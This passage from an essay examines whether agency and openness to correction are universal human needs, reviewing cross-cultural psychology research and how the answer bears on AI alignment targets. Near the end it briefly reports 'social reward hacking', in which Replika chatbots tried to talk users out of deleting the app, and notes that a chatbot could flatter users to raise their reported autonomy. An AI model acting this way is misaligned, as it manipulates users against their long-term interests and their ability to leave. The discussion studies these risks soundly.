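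The answers formed two clusters in all eight cultural regions the team distinguished. One, reflective orientation, included thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and recognising change. The other, socio-emotional awareness, included caring about other people's feelings and recognising that one might be wrong. These participants seem to have associated noticing change with clear thinking and admitting fallibility with being considerate, whereas in the argument from fallibility, error and change are two sources of the same problem.

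They also thought clear thinking mattered more. Ratings of wisdom correlated at 0.47 with reflective orientation and 0.23 with socio-emotional awareness. When two characters seemed equally reflective, people tended to rate the more socially aware one as slightly less wise, unless both were very reflective. Being ready to admit a mistake apparently does little to make someone seem wise if they don't think clearly.

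This evidence is about endorsement and comes from convenience samples, some made up entirely of students. But it counts against the idea that only Westerners connect humility with wisdom. The item about being wrong was not one of the three items whose relation to the two clusters differed by region.

### Taking correction from other people

Children have to learn most things from others, so they need to work out whom to believe. Psychologists call this *epistemic vigilance*. Castelain, Bernard and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of power and reason on young Maya children's endorsement*, studied it in a population where, according to anthropologists, adults mostly use power to influence children and rarely reason with them. The children, some only four years old, tended to believe a dominant speaker over a subordinate one, but not when the subordinate speaker gave a strong argument and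 the dominant one didn't. This would be surprising if children learned to respond to reasons only by hearing their parents give them.

Children can also appear more deferential than they are. Kathleen Corriveau and Paul Harris found in 2010 that Asian American preschoolers were more likely than other American preschoolers to agree with a group of adults who had picked the wrong line as the longest. When the children needed the right line for a practical task, they mostly relied on what they saw, so they may have agreed with the adults out of politeness.

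In *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025) asked 3,517 adults in 12 countries how they would make various everyday decisions. In one dilemma, a man can buy his family either an orchard or a herd of animals. Participants could follow their gut, think it through alone, take their friends' advice, or take the most common advice from strangers.

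Most people in every sample preferred to rely on themselves. The team estimated the overall figure at 83% in the first stage, with China lowest at 69% and Slovakia highest at 87%. It was 72% among 118 people from two indigenous communities in the Amazon, whom the researchers interviewed in person. Samples in which people saw themselves as more interdependent chose advice more often, but still less often than self-reliance. In several countries, people wrongly expected others in their culture to choose asking a friend most often.

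These results count against the view that only Westerners want to make up their own minds, but they don't show that people everywhere resist correction. In the first two stages, taking advice meant following it even against both one's own reasoning and one's gut feeling, which few sensible people would want to do. The researchers dropped this condition in the third stage, and self-reliance was still the most common choice, at 72%. But participants could not choose to ask friends, consider what they said and then decide, as a person open to correction probably would. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and people who say they would think a problem over alone may still talk to others about it.

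*Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* (Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about how people handle disagreement. *Intellectual humility* is the recognition that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong. Asking people how humble they are is a poor way to measure it, because an arrogant person may sincerely believe he is open-minded. Participants instead recalled three recent disagreements, including one in which they had been right and one in which they had been wrong. For each, they said whether they had done things such as listening carefully or thinking their own opinion was worth more.

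The researchers interviewed 2,567 adults in 136 villages in rural Honduras, where most people live on less than two dollars a day and a quarter of the participants had not finished primary school. They gave the same questions to 357 English-speaking and 236 Spanish-speaking people in the United States. The questionnaire passed the test for scalar invariance, so it seems to have measured much the same thing in all three groups. In each group, people reported more humility when they remembered being wrong than when they remembered being right.

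Differences between occasions, rather than between people, accounted for 74% and 81% of the variation in the American samples and about 56% in Honduras. So it may be misleading to call somebody an open or a closed person, since the same woman may listen to her sister about planting maize but not about religion.

This is strong evidence that villagers with little schooling can recognise that they have been wrong and consider another person's view. But the questions were about listening and thinking, not about whether anybody had changed her mind.

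### Changing one's mind

Peng and Nisbett's *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* is the best-known research on culture and conflicting opinions. They argued that Chinese people tend to look for a middle way between opposing views, keeping something from each, whereas Americans of European descent try to work out which side is right. When participants were given two claims that seemed to contradict each other, the Americans took more extreme positions, while the Chinese participants moderately accepted both claims.

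Neither habit is an ideal response to evidence. Someone who reads an objection to her view shouldn't become more sure of it, and someone who accepts both sides may give a bad argument too much credit. It also isn't obvious which habit makes people more open to correction. A person who expects the world to change may find it easier to revise a plan. But Peirce thought people start to inquire because doubt irritates them, and a person comfortable with a contradiction may feel no need to resolve it.

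Researchers disagree about how robust the difference is. A review of the first decade of work, *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), concluded that many studies had replicated and extended the basic finding. But the Eastern and Western participants in *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015) responded to contradiction in much the same way.

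*East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis by Julie Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues, which combined 139 studies of 23,629 people in 28 countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong had the highest average scores on a questionnaire about seeing oneself as contradictory and changeable. The scores were unrelated to collectivism, but most participants were urban university students. Both sides may be right if East Asians more often describe themselves as contradictory and changeable but weigh conflicting claims much as other people do.

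Sacred beliefs are a more serious challenge to the universalist, because some communities teach that certain beliefs must never change, though such a community can still be very open about everything else. A farmer who would never question scripture may try a new seed every year, and Amal, one of the Egyptian women in Mahmood's study, changed her mind about hypocrisy *because* of scripture. A person can also be devout and still admit that she might be mistaken. In *Intellectual humility in the context of existential commitment*, McLaughlin, Van Tongeren and colleagues (2023) studied 1,714 people in the United States, Hong Kong and the Netherlands, and treated commitment to a belief and humility about it as things that people can combine in different ways.

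The argument from fallibility also has little force against a belief that never interferes with anyone's aims, but it has much more when a sacred belief guides practical decisions. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because a young prophet said the dead would then rise and bring new herds. When this didn't happen, many believers blamed the neighbours who had refused to kill theirs, and tens of thousands of people starved. The Xhosa were already under great pressure from a cattle disease and the British, who took advantage of the famine. But they would have lost less if the believers had taken the first failure of the prophecy as evidence against it.

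### Correcting people of higher rank

In the Honduran villages, social norms discouraged workers from questioning their supervisors and wives from questioning their husbands. Even the word "disagreement" made some villagers uncomfortable, so the interviewers asked about "differences in opinion". People who tended to recall differences with someone of higher status reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more humility. It is hard to know whether humility is the right word, because a farmhand who listens carefully to his boss may be open to correction or afraid of losing his job.

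The same result means that people were less humble towards those of lower status. Women reported slightly less humility than men because they more often remembered disagreeing with somebody of lower status, such as a child. If people everywhere listen mainly to those of higher status, errors will be hardest to fix when the people in charge make them.

People in modern societies also defer to rank. In 1977, a Dutch airline captain began to take off in fog at Tenerife while another airliner was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear. The captain said it was, and the engineer didn't press him. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines have since trained junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. Everyone in that cockpit could notice errors and reason about them, so the freedom to correct superiors needs to be considered separately from those abilities.

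Concern for *face*, or one's standing in other people's eyes, can also keep people from correcting each other openly. An employee may say nothing about his manager's mistake in a meeting because pointing it out could humiliate them both, but he may be willing to mention it afterwards in private. Someone who watched only the meeting might wrongly conclude that nobody in the company could correct the manager.

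The Confucian tradition has a prescribed form for correcting superiors, called *remonstrance*. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a son may gently remonstrate with his parents, but should remain respectful and not resent them if they don't listen. The *Classic of Filial Piety* goes further, saying that a son has a duty to object when his father is about to do something wrong. When a disciple asks whether a son who obeys his father's every command is a good son, Confucius is appalled. He replies that in ancient times an emperor with seven ministers willing to remonstrate would not lose his empire, even if he had lost the Way, and that a father with one such son would not fall into wrongdoing.

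This is very close to the argument from fallibility. The text assumes that rulers and fathers make mistakes, and says what will happen to them if nobody points these out. It also treats openness as a property of groups rather than individuals, since the empire can survive a bad emperor if he has good ministers. Critics of universalism can't easily dismiss the argument as a Western import, because it comes from a tradition they often cite as an example of deference.

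Remonstrance has limits, however. It works only if the superior listens, and objecting could be dangerous. In the 1560s an official called Hai Rui was imprisoned after he criticised the Ming emperor for neglecting his duties. The duty to remonstrate also applies mainly to wrongdoing. If the pharmacist's father planned to sell fake medicine, she would have to object. It is less clear that she could object on the grounds that she would rather have studied music, and if she did, she should accept his answer, according to the *Analects*. Remonstrance allows her to correct her father but doesn't give her the right to overrule him about her own life.

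### Does it harm people to lack openness?

The evidence that people everywhere are open to correction is much stronger than the evidence that they need to be. People obviously need at least some openness, because a person who never noticed a mistake would be unlikely to survive childhood. The more informative question is whether less open people do worse, and whether they do so in every culture.

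Even within single countries, psychologists have only recently begun to study whether people need openness to correction to function well. Chukwudebe, Manalili and colleagues (2025) described the link between intellectual humility and well-being as "mostly unexplored". *Metacognitive and Interpersonal Intellectual Humility Are Asymmetrically Associated with Well-Being* (2026), by Michael Prinzing and colleagues, provides the fullest answer so far, and it casts doubt on the claim that people in every culture need this openness.

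*Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* (Dolan, 2026) describes research by Prinzing's team that distinguished respect for other people's ideas from awareness of one's own fallibility. The team surveyed 400 American adults and then followed 2,526 students at 14 American colleges and universities for two years. People who were more willing to learn from others found more meaning in life and had fewer symptoms of depression, while those who questioned their own opinions more found less meaning and had more symptoms. Students also tended to be more depressed and anxious when they doubted themselves more than usual.

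If self-doubt causes depression, one part of openness to correction makes people feel worse. The study can't establish that self-doubt causes depression, because depressed people may just be more inclined to doubt themselves. Another problem is that one item in the measure asks people whether they question their opinions because those opinions could be wrong. A woman who lies awake doubting everything would agree, but she may be no better than anyone else at noticing when she is wrong. The argument from fallibility is that people need to notice their real errors, which doesn't require them to keep worrying about imaginary ones.

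Noticing an error might feel bad and still be good for the person who notices it. People born unable to feel pain avoid a lot of suffering, but they often injure themselves badly. Mood questionnaires are therefore a poor test of whether people need to notice their mistakes. A better test would look at what people manage to do.

By that standard, the group discussions among the Maya are some of the best evidence available. People who listened to each other's arguments gave better answers, and the population was very unlike those usually studied. But the benefit was in solving reasoning tasks, which is much narrower than living well. *Intellectual Humility Predicts Empathic Accuracy and Empathic Resilience* reports three studies of 533 people in which more intellectually humble participants were better at judging what others were feeling. This skill is useful in any society, though the studies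 did not compare cultures.

In the humility study's English-speaking American sample, humbler people were more confident in their ability to get things done (a correlation of 0.34), possibly because it is easier to admit a mistake when one is confident of fixing it. In the Honduran sample, humbler people had slightly more education (a correlation of 0.09), and schooling may have made them humbler.

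The largest cross-cultural datasets cover a related idea, growth mindset. *Relationships between growth mindsets and math achievement across socioeconomic status* defines it as the belief that people can develop attributes such as intelligence through effort, good strategies and help from others. A growth mindset isn't the same as openness to correction, but a student who thinks she can improve has more reason to read the comments on her essay.

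*Effect of Intelligence Mindsets on Math Achievement for Chinese Primary School Students* reports that, in the 2018 PISA survey, students who thought they could become more intelligent scored 32 points higher in reading than students who thought they couldn't, even after adjustment for social background. This gap is about a third of a standard deviation. However, an earlier review found that a growth mindset went with better results in Asia, Oceania and North America, but in Europe a fixed mindset did. In *How growth mindset influences mathematics achievements*, a growth mindset did not directly predict how well Chinese middle school students did in maths. One suggested reason is that Chinese culture already values hard work so much that students have little room to work harder, whatever they believe about intelligence.

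This explanation would fit the universalist view, because Chinese students would then be working on their mistakes for a different reason. It would also mean that not everyone needs the *belief*. In *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries*, Madia, Gruijters and colleagues (2025) found that mindset accounted for at most about 3% of the effect of family background on test scores. This suggests that a growth mindset isn't the main reason privileged children do better, though it doesn't show how much one helps any given student.

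No study seems to have measured people's openness to correction across a wide range of cultures and then looked at how their lives went, although questionnaires for measuring it exist. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* includes a "corrigibility" scale, which had a broadly similar structure in English and German. *Distinct Burnout Profiles in Physicians* used a Romanian version, in which doctors report whether they appreciate being corrected when they are wrong. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, a measure of wise reasoning that includes intellectual humility showed metric invariance across cultural groups, which researchers need in order to compare how strongly it relates to other variables in each group.

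Researchers testing whether every culture needs openness to correction would also have to avoid assuming the answer. *Developing intellectual humility* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes humility as a virtue from humility as a trait that people happen to have. If psychologists call humility a virtue and define virtues as traits that help people flourish, their definition rules out finding that humility does harm.

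Most of these studies are also limited because they look for the effects of a person's openness only in that person's own life. A father who never admits a mistake may be cheerful, but if he is wrong about his daughter's career, she could spend forty years in the wrong job. A survey that compared his openness with his own happiness would miss this harm, so researchers would need to ask his daughter as well.

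## What further evidence would count for or against invariance?

Most studies so far show that people with more agency or openness to correction tend to do better, which is weaker than the invariance claim that people everywhere need these capacities. To test that claim, researchers have to study cases where universalists and their critics expect different results.

| | People who lack the capacity | People who move to a culture that values it less | A trial that gives people more of it |
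|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal function, varying form* | Almost never function well, in any culture | Still need it, but may exercise it differently | Helps people who had too little, in every culture |
| *Function that depends on endorsement* | Function badly only where the culture values the capacity | Come to need it less | Helps where the culture values the capacity and does little elsewhere |
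| *No common function* | Do badly in some societies and well in others, whatever those societies value | May need it more, less or as much as before | Helps in some places and not in others, and local values don't predict which |

The invariance claim is in the first row. The claims in all three rows are consistent with Americans doing badly when they can't set their own aims, so another study of American students won't show which one is right.

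Finding that autonomy does more good in some countries than in others would only weakly separate the rows, because self-determination theorists already accept that it may. A benefit half as large in China as in Canada would slightly favour the second row, while no benefit at all in China would strongly favour the second or third. Researchers therefore need to say beforehand how small a benefit counts as none, and to study enough people. Telling a correlation of 0.4 in one country from 0.2 in another takes about 325 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

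### Why a correlation doesn't show a need

Self-determination theorists claim that satisfying basic psychological needs is necessary for optimal development, not just correlated with it. Ding and Kuvaas (2025) collected statements of this claim in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, including Deci and Ryan's statement in 2000 that optimal development "requires satisfaction of all three needs; one or two are not enough".

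The usual regression models can't test whether a capacity is necessary, because they assume that one good thing can make up for the lack of another. In such a model, someone with little autonomy might do fine if she has plenty of friends. But if autonomy is a prerequisite, nothing can make up for its absence, just as extra calories can't prevent scurvy in someone who gets no vitamin C. So if a capacity is necessary, people who lack it should almost never function well, though people who have it may still function poorly because they are missing something else.

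Dul (2016), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, gives an example from university admissions. In 2009, 342 people applied to a graduate programme in sociology at Berkeley. Of the 99 who scored below 620 on a maths test, one got in, after a professor vouched for his or her quantitative ability. Of the 243 who scored 620 or more, 34 got in. A good score was very nearly necessary, yet the ordinary correlation between having one and getting in is only 0.19. (Dul reports 0.6, using a coefficient that assumes a continuous scale behind each yes-or-no answer.)

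Dul proposes *necessary condition analysis*, which starts with a plot of the supposed need on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If the need is real, the upper left corner will be empty, because nobody will have a low score on the need and a high score on the outcome. Researchers draw a ceiling line along the edge of the empty area and calculate what share of the plot lies above it. According to *Chapter 4 Data analysis*, part of an online guide to the method, a share above 0.1 is one common standard for a relevant effect. They then shuffle the scores many times to see how often unrelated variables would leave so much empty space.

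Suppose we score ten women from 1 to 10 on how well they can set their own aims and on how well they function:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Functioning | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

The correlation is 0.72, about twice what Vite and colleagues found for autonomy and well-being in schoolchildren. But A can hardly set aims and still functions as well as anybody, so the ceiling line is flat and the empty share is zero. She could be the pharmacist, cheerful and good at her job. If she had scored 2 for functioning instead of 9, the correlation would have been 0.96 and the empty share 0.68 (the empty rectangle would measure 7 by 7, and the whole plot 9 by 8).

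One person shouldn't normally decide the matter, since A may have misread the questions. Researchers usually tolerate a few exceptions, as Dul does with the Berkeley applicant, but they should also talk to those people. If A's answers prove accurate and every town has more people like her, then setting one's own aims is useful but not necessary.

The method can also identify a necessary condition that has little practical importance. If ten other women scored 1 through 10 for setting aims and, respectively, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 10 for functioning, the empty share would be 0.63, nearly as big as before, though all of them would be doing well. A woman in this group would need the capacity to reach a 10 for functioning, but not to get by. Almost any strong correlation will leave the upper left corner fairly empty, and the shuffling test doesn't help, because it only rules out that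 the two scores are unrelated.

This is a reason for caution about the first results. Ding and Kuvaas studied 550 employees in Germany and 417 in the United Kingdom and the United States. They concluded that satisfying all three of the theory's needs was generally necessary for several outcomes, including life satisfaction, and that a lack of it limited enjoyment of work and vigour most. *Questionable necessity effects of basic psychological needs at work* is a comment disputing their conclusion. (Dul and others have defended the method against a separate critique, which they said had applied it incorrectly.)

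In *The bare necessities*, Olafsen and Marescaux (2026) applied the method to three samples of employees and also looked at frustration. The results varied, but employees generally needed autonomy, and needed not to have it frustrated, to do well. Relatedness was necessary only for some outcomes. This seems at odds with the importance the theory gives it, but an employee with dull colleagues may have a loving family. Somebody with a bossy manager may likewise get enough autonomy at home, so researchers should measure needs across a person's whole life.

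Neither study compared cultures, so neither can distinguish between the rows of the table. There is an easy way to do so with the same method, because, as Dul points out, researchers can test for necessity by studying only successes. They could ask people in a village which of their neighbours are doing best, then find out whether any of those neighbours lack the capacity. Interviewing only unhappy people wouldn't work, because even if every unhappy daughter in a town were obedient, the happy ones might be obedient too.

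### Choosing which cultures to compare

In the 2005 article that set out their levels of universality, Norenzayan and Heine described three ways of looking for universals. The simplest is to compare two cultures. In 2010 Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues compared adults in the United States and Japan. The most consistent predictor of health and well-being was a sense of personal control among the Americans and an absence of strained relationships among the Japanese. This favours the second row, though control could still be useful in Japan while mattering less there. Matching results would have been weak evidence for the first row, because both countries are rich democracies where people spend many years in school.

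Any two cultures differ in many ways, and any of these could explain a difference in results. Norenzayan and Heine's second strategy, *triangulation*, narrows down the possible explanations by adding at least one more culture. In 2008 Ayse Uskul, Kitayama and Richard Nisbett compared farmers, fishermen and herders in the same region of Turkey. The herders, who work more independently, paid less attention to context in tests of perception than the other two groups. Since all three groups shared a country and a language, the difference in their work was a plausible cause. A similar study could check whether people who rarely set their own aims do worse among herders than among farmers.

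The third strategy is to survey many cultures. This is the best way to test whether a benefit depends on endorsement, because researchers can check whether the benefit is larger in cultures that value the capacity more. Ashley Fulmer and colleagues did something similar in 2010 with data on more than 7,000 people in 28 societies. They found, for instance, that extraversion was linked to higher well-being especially in societies where most people were extraverted. If agency followed this pattern and its benefit disappeared in the societies that valued it least, the second row would be right.

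Most surveys miss people who never went to school, so small-scale societies matter more to this question than their size suggests. The Aka, who hunt and gather in the Central African Republic, value autonomy highly and largely let children decide what to do. Their farming neighbours, the Ngandu, expect children to respect and obey their elders. Adam Boyette and Barry Hewlett followed children aged 4 to 16 in both groups through their daily lives and reported in 2017 that Aka children received less instruction than Ngandu children, and were as likely to get it from other children as from adults.

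The Aka are a good counterexample to the idea that only Westerners value autonomy, but valuing autonomy doesn't show that people need it to function. Testing that would require finding out how Aka and Ngandu children fare as adults. If Ngandu adults who had never decided much for themselves were as healthy and capable as other Ngandu adults, that would count against the first row. Comparing the two groups' averages would be less useful, because foragers and farmers also differ in diet, mobility and power. Comparing people within each group avoids much of that problem.

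### Old records and Galton's problem

Researchers can reach even more societies by reading what ethnographers have written. Oliver Curry and colleagues (2019) searched the records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives, returning favours and deferring to superiors. In 961 of 962 cases, people thought the behaviour was good. The exception came from the island of Chuuk, where people could admire a man for openly stealing from others because it showed his strength.

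An older study bears more directly on agency. In 1959 Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared child-rearing in 104 societies, using ratings based on ethnographies. Herders and farmers, who have stores of food to look after, tended to train children to be obedient and responsible, while hunters and fishermen tended to train them to be self-reliant.

Both studies are about what people value or teach. An archive could provide evidence about function if coders looked for individuals who couldn't plan, or who never listened to anyone, and recorded what happened to them. If such people fared badly in nearly every society with records of them, that would strongly support the first row. But ethnographers seldom followed one person's life for long, and they were more likely to write about a notorious fool than about a quiet woman who let her brothers make the decisions, so a lack of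 cases like hers in the archive wouldn't show that there were none.

Another difficulty with comparing societies is that they may not be independent cases, since they copy their neighbours and inherit customs from common ancestors. This is called *Galton's problem*, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1888 when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. If twenty villages descend from one village and share a custom, they may be evidence of only one event.

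A standard formula gives a sense of its size. If *n* societies fall into families of *m* societies each, and members of the same family resemble each other with a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent societies. Sixty societies in twelve families of five, with ρ at 0.6, are worth 60 / 3.4, or about 18. One remedy is to pick societies from different families, as the designers of the 60-society sample that Curry's team used tried to do. Another is to use a family tree of languages to estimate how closely societies are related and adjust for it.

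Countries are not independent cases either. Universalists often list countries in which autonomy goes with well-being, but many of those countries share a religion, a former coloniser or a model of schooling. Even if the link is real in each of them, it may be weak evidence about a society that shares none of these things. The same problem arises when critics report that a link is stronger in individualistic countries, because those countries are often related to each other.

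### People who move and places that change

Evidence from migrants would help test invariance because the same person lives under two sets of values. Consider a woman who never learned to set her own aims and seems to function well in a town where nobody expects her to. If people need agency only where their culture endorses it, she should start to struggle after moving to a city where everyone else sets their own aims. The invariance claim implies that she was functioning less well than she seemed to even before she moved.

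In 2007 Valery Chirkov and colleagues studied Chinese students in Belgium and Canada. Those who had gone abroad for their own reasons adapted better than those who had gone because of pressure. This is what self-determination theory predicts, but the study observed students only after they had moved, and those who were doing badly for other reasons may have remembered more pressure. A better study would begin before people left and include some who stayed. Even then, emigrants are unlikely to be typical of people who set few aims of their own.

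The Chinese state once assigned people to two similar farms, one growing rice, which takes more cooperation, and the other growing wheat. Thomas Talhelm and Xiawei Dong reported in 2024 that the rice farmers were less individualistic. Since the farmers hadn't picked their crop, culture probably changed them. Talhelm and Dong didn't test what the farmers needed, but a researcher could check whether having little say in one's life does less harm on the rice farm.

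Communities can also change without moving. Patricia Greenfield and colleagues watched girls in a Maya community in Mexico learn to weave, and returned about two decades later to watch the next generation. Trade had become more important by then. Mothers had guided the earlier girls closely, but the later girls worked more on their own. If researchers had also recorded how well the girls were doing, they could have seen whether those with little independence fared worse only after the change. Such a pattern would fit the second or third row, or Kağıtçıbaşı's view that obedience works in one kind of economy and fails in another.

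### Trials, and outcomes that don't depend on mood

The most direct test of whether people need something is to take it away. In 1939 the American surgeon John Crandon went without vitamin C for about six months and gave himself scurvy. No ethics committee would let psychologists deprive people of agency like this, so they have to find people who already have too little and give some of them more.

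The students in the South Korean trial of teacher training weren't badly deprived before it began. Netta Weinstein and colleagues came closer to testing badly deprived people in 2016, with a small trial among Syrian refugees. Activities designed to meet the refugees' psychological needs seemed to reduce their distress. However, the activities targeted relatedness and competence as well as autonomy, so the trial can't show which helped.

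A study by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin in an American nursing home in the 1970s is a useful model for testing agency. They encouraged residents on one floor to make their own decisions and gave each a plant to look after. Residents on another floor also got plants, but heard that the staff would take care of everything. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. With so few people and only two floors, the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger version in Korea, Kenya and Peru would be informative, because nursing homes everywhere have residents who have lost control over their days, and researchers can compare deaths across languages without translation.

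Trials outside the West should also test choice and endorsement separately, since Western trials tend to combine them. One group could get more choices, another could get reasons to endorse what they already have to do, and a third could get both. If endorsement helped everywhere but choice helped only in some places, the result would support self-determination theorists' view of autonomy and count against the view that everyone needs to choose for herself. If a trial found no benefit, a universalist could say that it offered the capacity in the wrong form, so researchers need to agree with local people on the right form before the trial starts.

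The link between behaviour and physical health can also vary with culture. In 2015 Kitayama and colleagues reported that Americans who expressed more anger had worse markers of inflammation and heart health, while Japanese people who expressed more anger had better ones. This may be because mostly high-status people are free to show anger in Japan. Measuring the body instead of mood therefore doesn't automatically favour universalists. If the link between personal control and physical health also reversed between cultures, that would be some of the strongest evidence against their view, because modesty in answering questionnaires couldn't explain it.

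### A database for testing universality

*Why we need a living meta-analysis of self-determination theory* (Howard and Slemp, 2026) describes a public database of about 30,000 results from more than 2,000 articles. Howard and Slemp want researchers to keep adding to it. One reason they are building it is that smaller collections often have too little data to test whether the psychological needs the theory proposes are universal.

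Howard and Slemp haven't run that test yet. As a demonstration, they compared how much autonomy support students reported in different countries, using 541 samples. The average was 63% of the way up the scale. Chinese students reported more support than average, at 66%, but they also reported more thwarting of their autonomy, at 45%, than students in any other country with enough data. A country's individualism did not predict how much support its students reported. These are only comparisons of averages, and Howard and Slemp caution that they haven't established invariance for all the scales.

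They suggest that future researchers look at whether the links between the theory's variables differ by country or change over time. China would be a good place to start, since reported support there rose by about one percentage point a year between 2007 and 2022. If the link between support and well-being stayed the same while support became more common, that would favour the first row.

The database will still have gaps when it is much bigger. Only 21 countries had the five samples needed to estimate average autonomy support, and none of them is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Fewer than 4% of the 541 samples came from experiments or interventions. The database already contains the studies that Bradshaw's and Slemp's teams analysed, so if it confirms their findings, it will partly be repeating the same evidence. And because it stores summaries such as correlations rather than each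 person's answers, it can't show whether the upper left corner of a plot is empty. It could help establish that autonomy is linked to well-being everywhere, but not that anyone needs autonomy.

### A restrictive community that says it is happy

The hardest result to interpret would be high reported well-being in a community that restricts a capacity. The Amish are a mild example. They end formal schooling at about 14, expect members to submit to the church's rules, and shun those who leave after baptism. Robert Biswas-Diener and colleagues surveyed a group of Amish people in a 2005 study and found that most were fairly satisfied with their lives.

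A critic may see this as a refutation of the invariance claim, and a universalist may suspect that the Amish don't know what they are missing. Neither should be so quick. To read such a case fairly, researchers would have to measure at least these things:

- *Whether people lack the capacity.* A community can restrict some choices and leave plenty of others. Many Amish people run farms or businesses, which takes a lot of planning. Researchers could see how people cope with a problem that the rules don't cover.
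- *Who has left.* Suppose 15 of every 100 children leave when they grow up, and they had rated their lives at 4 out of 10 before leaving. If the 85 who stay average 8, a survey of the community will report 8, but the average for everyone who grew up there was 7.4.
- *How the least powerful members are doing.* A high average can hide a miserable minority, and people may not admit to misery while a relative or an elder is listening.
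- *What else the community provides.* Close families and security in old age might make people happy in spite of the restriction. Comparing members who are more and less restricted would help to separate the two.
- *Whether people want what they lack.* In *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements* (2009), three studies found that people who felt short of autonomy, competence or relatedness wanted more of it. If nobody in the community wants more say, that is some evidence that they don't feel short of it. But they may have adapted to having few options, so researchers should also ask people who know about the alternatives and could afford to leave.
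- *What happens when circumstances change.* A community that never questions its elders may do well until the price of milk collapses or the elders make a serious mistake.
- *Health, and effects on other people.* Medical records and the lives of members' children can reveal harm that the members themselves don't report.

Universalists and their critics should both say in advance which of these results would change their minds. Suppose a community's members clearly couldn't set their own aims, yet few of them left, the weakest were as healthy and content as the strongest, and all this remained true through a bad decade. Universalists could not then reasonably insist that these people must be functioning badly. But if the reported happiness disappeared once researchers counted the people who had left and spoke to the youngest wives in private, the high survey score would give critics no reason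 to think that people there can do without the capacity to set their own aims.

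## Why does the answer matter for what AI systems should be aligned to?

More than a billion people a month now use AI systems such as chatbots, and some of them ask about decisions like the pharmacist's. Researchers call the work of getting these systems to behave as they should *alignment*. A system's *alignment target* is whatever it is meant to serve or be guided by, such as its users' instructions, their preferences, a set of rules or human well-being. If everyone needs certain capacities, protecting them might be part of the target. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

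1. People's preferences are too unstable, and too easy to manipulate, to be the whole target.
2. A system that people use all over the world needs a standard that doesn't belong to one culture.
3. Capacities that all human beings need in order to function could supply such a standard.
4. So anyone who wants to use agency or openness to correction in this way must first show that people in every culture need them.

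Writers on alignment tend to rely on parts of this argument rather than all of it. It gets weaker as it goes on.

### Why not just give people what they want?

Developers train most chatbots partly by asking people which of several answers they prefer, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like those. Julia Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that this treats preferences as a stand-in for values. Preferences are often a poor stand-in, because people's choices also reflect their circumstances and uncertainty. She cites research by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

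*Alignment to What?* (2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong by hagen b, argues more broadly against aligning AI to preferences, because they shift with mood, framing and incentives, and people can want things that hurt them or others. Improving people's preferences doesn't help, according to the essay, because we would need a standard for what counts as an improvement. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, proposed that a powerful system should do what humanity would want if we knew more and were more the people we wished we were. But to work out what a better version of the pharmacist would want, the system must already know which changes would make her better.

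*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem more specific to AI. A chatbot that talks to somebody for months can change what she wants, though engineers usually assume that people's preferences exist before they use a system and stay the same afterwards. The paper uses the term *social reward hacking* for a system's use of social cues to get short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Some Replika chatbots, for example, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. A system designed to satisfy preferences can succeed by making people easier to please as well as by giving better answers.

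This is convincing, but it shows only that preferences can't be the *whole* target. If a young woman says she wants to study pharmacy, that is still a very good reason to help her. Anyone who discounts what she says also needs to explain what gives them the right to do so, which was Jaggar's objection to Nussbaum.

Replacing preferences with psychological needs doesn't remove the danger of manipulation either, at least if researchers measure needs by asking people how they feel. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It suggests tracking changes in users' sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs in self-determination theory (SDT), as an early sign of whether a system is helping. But a chatbot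 could raise all three by telling the pharmacist that she is decisive, talented and loved. She would then report more autonomy without having any more say in her life.

Laukkonen and colleagues don't want to rely on such signs alone. They complain that existing tests of whether AI supports flourishing mostly assess a model's answers to single questions. They want researchers to follow users over time and record what they can do as well as how they feel, which would be much harder to fake.

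### Does everyone need the same standard?

A few companies make the models that most people use, so a bias in one model can reach every country at once. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against training data that reflects only "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco". They also cite findings that the leading models' values differ far less than people's do.

But it is hard to establish which culture a model leans towards. Li describes a 2025 paper by Khan and colleagues, who examined the usual method of giving models the surveys that researchers give to people. They concluded that the results were unstable, that a model's leanings on one set of issues did not reliably predict its leanings on others, and that prompting a model to represent a particular culture was unreliable. Sometimes the apparent leaning came from the design of the test. In another paper that Li cites, models showed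 a coherent set of values only when researchers gave them a personality to play. Questionnaires can also mislead when people in two countries answer them differently, but people usually have some values to ask about, which may not be true of a model.

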